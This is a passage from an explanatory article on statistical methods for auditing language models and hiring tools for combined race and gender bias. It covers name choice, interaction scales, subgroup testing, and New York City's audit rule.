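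| Approval rate | Penalties add up | Black men do worst | Black women do worst by far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 93.0% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| White women | 91.1% | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Black men | 90.9% | 89.4% | 92.4% |
| Black women | 89.0% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Interaction | 0 | +6.0 points | −6.0 points |

The same is true of the 12 later models with both results, including GPT-5.4-mini, which had no clear gap on either measure. Gao and colleagues could supply the real numbers without querying the models again, because they already have each model's answers for each group.

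### What names signal besides race and gender

Most audits assume that a set of names differs only in race and gender. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) tested part of this assumption by asking 7,881 online workers in the United States which race they associated with first names. Respondents recognised Black names as Black 91.8 per cent of the time when the names were typically given by the least educated mothers, but only 59.5 per cent of the time when they were typically given by the most educated. They recognised Black men's names 77.3 per cent of the time and Black women's names 71.9 per cent of the time.

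Unequal recognition can create an interaction out of nothing. If an employer who doesn't recognise a Black name treats the applicant as white, then

measured racial gap = share of employers who recognise the name × true racial gap

If the true gap were 10 points for both men and women, an audit with Gaddis's average rates would measure 7.7 points for men and 7.2 for women. If the researchers happened to choose men's names from the best-recognised group and women's from the worst, they would measure 9.2 and 6.0. The false interaction of 3.2 points would be larger than the interaction in either Kline and colleagues' experiment or GPT-3.5's pass rates.

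Language models seem better than people at identifying the race and gender an application is meant to signal. When Gaebler and colleagues asked their models for the race and gender of the altered candidates, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases. Those applications also had matching surnames, titles and pronouns, so the models had more information than a first name alone.

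Class is harder to rule out. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys of 11,530 people. Respondents thought people with Black names had less education and lower incomes than people with white or Asian names, and placed people with Hispanic names lower still. Stating the person's education did not remove the difference in perceived class between Black and white names, though the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

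A lower score for a Black name could therefore be partly a reaction to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred class from names. Even if they did, an applicant who loses an interview because a recruiter associates Black names with poverty has still lost it because of a racial association, which is a good reason to count the result as racial discrimination. Class could still distort a comparison between Black men and Black women, because the men's names on a list may suggest a lower class than the women's names do.

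Gaddis's data could help separate the effects of race and class. In New York birth records, about 92 per cent of children named DaQuan had Black mothers, as did about 92 per cent of those named Jabari. But only 12.8 per cent of the DaQuans' mothers had been to college, compared with 56.8 per cent of the Jabaris'. If a model marked down both names equally, it would probably be reacting to race, and if it marked down only DaQuan, probably to class.

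Names can also suggest age. Gao and colleagues took some of their names from the 2004 experiment, which used names given to babies in the late 1970s. Someone born then would be about 50 in 2026, which is unusual for an applicant to an entry-level job. This need not distort the racial gap, because both names in a racial pair could come from those years, but it makes the candidates less typical.

Even a perfect list of distinctively Black names would cover only a minority of Black applicants. Only 18.9 per cent of the Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers chose more often than white mothers did.

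### Rare names and too few names

The equivalent of a person's familiarity with a name is, for a language model, how often the name appears in its training text, which researchers can partly measure. In Wilson and Caliskan's audit, for example, the racial preference reversed once the white names were no more common than the Black ones.

Both versions of the test are useful. Testing with names at their realistic frequencies shows what would happen to actual applicants, and a tool that penalises rare names will hurt Black applicants whatever the reason. This version is closer to a question about disparate impact. Testing with equally common names comes closer to showing whether the tool responds to race itself, which is more a question of disparate treatment.

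The name frequencies are rough because counts from web text include other uses of the same words. Wilson and Caliskan's list includes May, Hope, Virginia, Kenya and Jackson, which are also a month, a noun, a state, a country and a very common surname. Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) warn about this problem in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, using the example of Cloud, which some people in China use as an English first name. They recommend that researchers separately measure a name's frequency, its length, its associations and the way a model splits it into tokens.

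Comparing names within one group would show how much a name's frequency matters when race and gender stay the same. Wilson and Caliskan's lists contain enough variation for this test. By their counts, Jackson is about 300 times as common as Dewayne, and both are on their list of Black men's names.

The small number of names also limits how precise an audit can be. Researchers can generate a million résumés, but if each group has only 20 names, they have sampled only 20 examples of how the model responds to that group's names. Suppose that individual names move a score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point, for reasons unrelated to race or gender. The standard error of the interaction from this source alone is

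√(4 × 1² ÷ 20) ≈ 0.45 points

More résumés would not reduce this error, which is almost exactly the size of the 0.459 interaction that An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's scores. The 1-point figure is hypothetical, so the match doesn't show that their result was due to chance. But none of the three studies' error estimates account for the choice of names. An and colleagues account for differences between jobs, Gao and colleagues for differences between postings, and Gaebler and colleagues for differences between applications. An audit could account for the choice of names by using many more of them and publishing the average result for each one.

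### Percentage points or ratios?

The interaction in the previous section was a difference between two differences in percentage points. A researcher could equally compare ratios:

ratio interaction = (Black women ÷ Black men) ÷ (white women ÷ white men)

A value of 1 means no interaction on this scale. The two measures can disagree about the same callbacks, as two invented employers show:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
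|---|---|---|
| White men | 20% | 20% |
| White women | 10% | 15% |
| Black men | 10% | 15% |
| Black women | 5% | 10% |
| Interaction in points | +5 | 0 |
| Ratio interaction | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Whether race and gender penalties appear to interact can depend on whether callback rates are compared as ratios or in percentage points. For example, two hypothetical employers each call back 20% of white men. Employer A halves an applicant's chances for being Black and halves them again for being a woman, so it calls back 10% of Black men, 10% of white women and 5% of Black women. There is no interaction in ratios, but in points Black women do better than the separate penalties predict, since subtracting 10 points twice would leave them with no callbacks. Employer B instead subtracts 5 points for each penalty. There is no interaction in points, but there is one in ratios, because Black women's rate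 is a third lower than Black men's, while white women's is only a quarter lower than white men's.

This is not a quirk of these numbers. If w is the rate for white men, and being Black and being a woman multiply it by r and g, the interaction in points is

wrg − wr − wg + w = w(1 − r)(1 − g)

This is zero only if race or gender makes no difference, so when both matter, an interaction must appear on at least one of the two scales.

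Even in real data, the sign of the interaction can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, the interaction was −0.22 percentage points, a slight extra disadvantage for Black women. As a ratio, it was (6.63 ÷ 5.83) ÷ (9.89 ÷ 8.87), or about 1.02, a slight advantage. Both results are far too close to no interaction for the data to establish either an extra disadvantage or an advantage.

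Percentage points translate directly into people, so a gap of 5 points is 5 applicants in every 100. They also give the same answer, with the sign reversed, if the researcher counts rejections instead of callbacks. With ratios, the answer depends on which is counted, and Employer A's ratio interaction is 1.00 for callbacks but 0.94 for rejections. The case for ratios is that the four-fifths rule uses them, and that a loss of 2 points means far more to a group with a 4 per cent callback rate than to one with a rate of 90 per cent.

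For most audits of language models, the choice of scale hardly matters because the gaps are small. With gaps of about 2 points and an approval rate of 93 per cent for white men, the formula gives a difference of less than 0.05 points between the two scales. The choice also does not affect An and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 scored Black men below white men but Black women above white women. When the racial gap changes direction like this, both scales show an interaction. A claim that one group suffers "more" than another depends much more on the scale.

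### How many groups should an audit test?

Two races and two genders make four groups. Seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes make 14, and adding two age bands and disability status makes 56. A company with 1,000 applicants would then average about 18 per group.

The four-fifths rule produces more false alarms for small groups. Suppose a tool selects half of a very large comparison group and gives members of a smaller group the same chance of selection. If the smaller group has 20 members, the tool will select 7 or fewer of them about 13 per cent of the time, which gives an impact ratio below 0.8. With 200 members, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is about 0.2 per cent.

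Testing for statistical significance controls these errors but misses real problems. If the tool selects members of the group of 20 35 per cent of the time, a standard test will detect the problem in about a quarter of cases. With 56 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 94 per cent. A careful auditor would therefore make each test stricter, and so miss even more real problems.

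*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises fixed thresholds because they treat small and large populations alike. It also discusses measures that multiply a group's disparity by its share of the population. This weighting makes the estimates more stable but gives small groups little influence on the result. A 30-point gap for a group that makes up 2 per cent of applicants would score 0.6, while a 2-point gap for a group that makes up 40 per cent would score 0.8.

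Himmelreich and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe measuring bias across small intersectional groups as both a statistical and a moral problem. Measures that combine the raw estimates for many tiny groups risk becoming nonsensical, because each estimate is mostly noise. Tolerating larger disparities in small groups avoids this, but risks being morally inadequate because it gives people less protection for having a rare combination of traits. Himmelreich and colleagues set out minimal requirements for a measure, show that some existing measures fail them, and argue that they can be met.

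Another approach is to search for the worst-treated group instead of testing every group in turn. Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, proved that this search is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning, in which a program looks for a rule that predicts outcomes slightly better than chance. Take a tool that accepts half of all applicants, and a subgroup that makes up a share α of them and has an acceptance rate β below average. Somebody who guesses "rejected" for members of the subgroup and "accepted" for everyone else will be right with probability

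½ + 2αβ

If a hiring tool accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants but only 30 of the 100 in one subgroup, it rejects 70 people in that subgroup and accepts 470 outside it. Someone who guesses that the tool rejects everyone in the subgroup and accepts everyone else will be right 540 times, or 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. An auditor can therefore train a program to predict the tool's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If the program beats chance, the rule it has learned describes a badly treated group.

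*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains that the search can be extremely hard in the worst case, but ordinary machine learning methods make it practical. It also describes follow-up research from 2019, which found that common methods for making a program fair often satisfied the tests for single characteristics but left substantial disparities for groups defined by a combination of them.

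A search will always find some group that did worst, so the auditor has to confirm the result on fresh data. Confirming a disparity still doesn't settle whether the group matters. One view is that auditors should test the combinations they have historical reasons to worry about, as Crenshaw did with Black women. This keeps the number of tests small, but an audit limited to Black women would have missed the low scores for Black men in An and colleagues' study. A wider search would catch those scores, but it would also flag many combinations that nobody has ever singled out for mistreatment. Auditors can combine the two approaches fairly well by naming a few groups in advance, testing them strictly, and treating anything else that a search finds as a hypothesis. This is easy to do with language models because auditors can readily produce new résumés.

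### Do word associations predict hiring decisions?

Some researchers measure combined bias inside the model, before it makes any decision. In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases* (2021), Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan extended the Word Embedding Association Test to models in which a word's embedding depends on the sentence around it. For two sets of names, X and Y, and two sets of descriptive words, A and B, the basic test calculates:

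s(name) = average similarity to A − average similarity to B

effect size = [average s for X − average s for Y] ÷ standard deviation of s over all the names

Guo and Caliskan repeated the test with embeddings taken from many sentences and combined the results. They also found associations with combined groups, such as African American women, that the model did not attach to African Americans or to women in general. This suggests that a model can learn combined stereotypes from text without any hiring data.

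These associations may not affect a model's decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared association scores with biased behaviour in working systems, such as programs that detect hate speech. They found no reliable relationship between the two across tasks and languages, so a developer could lower a model's association score without making its decisions any fairer.

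That objection seems weaker for tools that rank résumés by embeddings, because those tools select résumés by similarity score. Even small shifts in the score can matter. In Wilson and Caliskan's study, a résumé from the right occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher in similarity to the job description than one from the wrong occupation.

But the same study shows how badly a bare association can predict the outcome for a full document. Wilson and Caliskan repeated their tests with résumés cut down to a name and a job title:

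| Tests that significantly favoured | Full résumés | Name and title only |
|---|---|---|
| White names | 85.1% | 62.9% |
| Black names | 8.6% | 33.3% |
| Men's names | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Women's names | 11.1% | 33.3% |

The models favoured Black names and women's names far more often when they saw only a name and a title than when they saw full résumés. Anyone who tested only the short versions would have badly underestimated how often the complete system favoured white applicants. Association tests help show what a model has learned and which groups to audit, but they can't replace an audit of the decisions.

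### New York City's rule on combined groups

Anti-discrimination rules often treat race and gender separately, according to VoxDev. New York City's Local Law 144 is an exception. Since July 2023 it has required employers who use automated tools to screen applicants to commission an independent audit and publish the impact ratios. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, the law does not require employers to act on a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Only 19 audits appeared in its first six months.

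The city's rules require the auditor to calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. Each ratio compares a category with the most selected one. The seven racial and ethnic categories come from a federal reporting form and, combined with the two sexes, make 14 combinations. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, but must justify the omission and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate.

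A percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small for a precise estimate. An auditor may omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 if the tool has screened 100,000 people, even though 1,900 is easily enough, but must publish the ratio for a group of 10 if the tool has screened 500.

In Gaebler and colleagues' pool of 801 teachers, about 10 per cent were Hispanic and 33 per cent were men. If those proportions were independent, the pool would include about 26 Hispanic men, or 3.3 per cent, so the rule would require an impact ratio for them. If half of them were selected, the margin of error on their selection rate would be about 19 percentage points either way. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the impact ratios in this research were too imprecise for strong conclusions even for race and gender separately.

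For tools that give scores, the rules count an applicant as successful if the score is above the median. The employer may use a different cut-off, which can change the gaps between groups. Ties are also a problem for a model like GPT-3.5, which usually gives scores in multiples of five. If 30 per cent of applicants score below 75, 35 per cent score exactly 75 and the rest score higher, the median is 75 and only 35 per cent count as successful.

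Auditors who lack data on race may be tempted to guess it from applicants' names. Gautam and colleagues accept, with reservations, experiments that give a model the names of imaginary people, but they reject using names to classify real people. They cite a study in which name-based programs misclassified people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and North African 55 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for people who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. An audit based on such guesses would calculate its ratios with many Black applicants in the wrong category.

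### What a sound audit would report

The most useful addition to an experiment on a model would be the selection rate and number of candidates for every combination of race and gender. Readers could then calculate the interaction between race and gender, in percentage points or ratios, and see whether an average hides it. The experiment should report the rates at several cut-offs, including the one an employer would use, along with the dated model version and the exact prompt. If all the audits of GPT-3.5 had done this, it would be much easier to tell why they disagree.

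The report should also list the names, along with how common each one is, how people perceive it, and its average result. The margin of error should account for the choice of names. Résumés without names would show whether a gap comes from lower ratings for one group or higher ratings for others. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, for instance, one version of DeepSeek raised its rating of a human resources résumé only when the name was a woman's, so the gap came from a bonus for women rather than a penalty for men.

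When an audit of real applicants has only a few people from a group in each job, it can combine evidence across jobs without pooling them into one rate. For each job, the auditor multiplies the number of applicants in the group by the job's overall selection rate to get the expected number of selections, then adds up the expected and actual numbers across jobs. Suppose 20 jobs each have 6 applicants who are Black women, and each job selects half of all its applicants. The expected total is 60. If the actual total is 42, the shortfall is about 3.3 standard deviations, which would almost never happen by chance, even though 6 applicants are too few to show a gap reliably in any single job. Opposite gaps in different jobs would still cancel out in the total, so the auditor should also publish the count for each job, even when it is small.
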